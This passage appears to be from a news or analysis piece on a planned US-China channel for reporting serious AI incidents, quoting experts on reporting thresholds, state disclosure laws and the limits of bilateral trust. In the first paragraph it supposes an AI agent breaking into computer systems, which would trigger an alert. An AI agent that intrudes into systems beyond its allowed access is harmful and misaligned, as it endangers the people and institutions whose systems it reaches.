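Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own developers report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for alerting each other. California already requires such reports and New York soon will, but developers send them to the states, which have no part in the dialogue. Triolo thought an AI agent that broke into computer systems in either country would be likely to trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

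Sharing test methods and incident reports could build the trust needed for cooperation in an assurance game. Nothing announced so far limits how fast developers in either country may advance, or penalises a government that relaxes its rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
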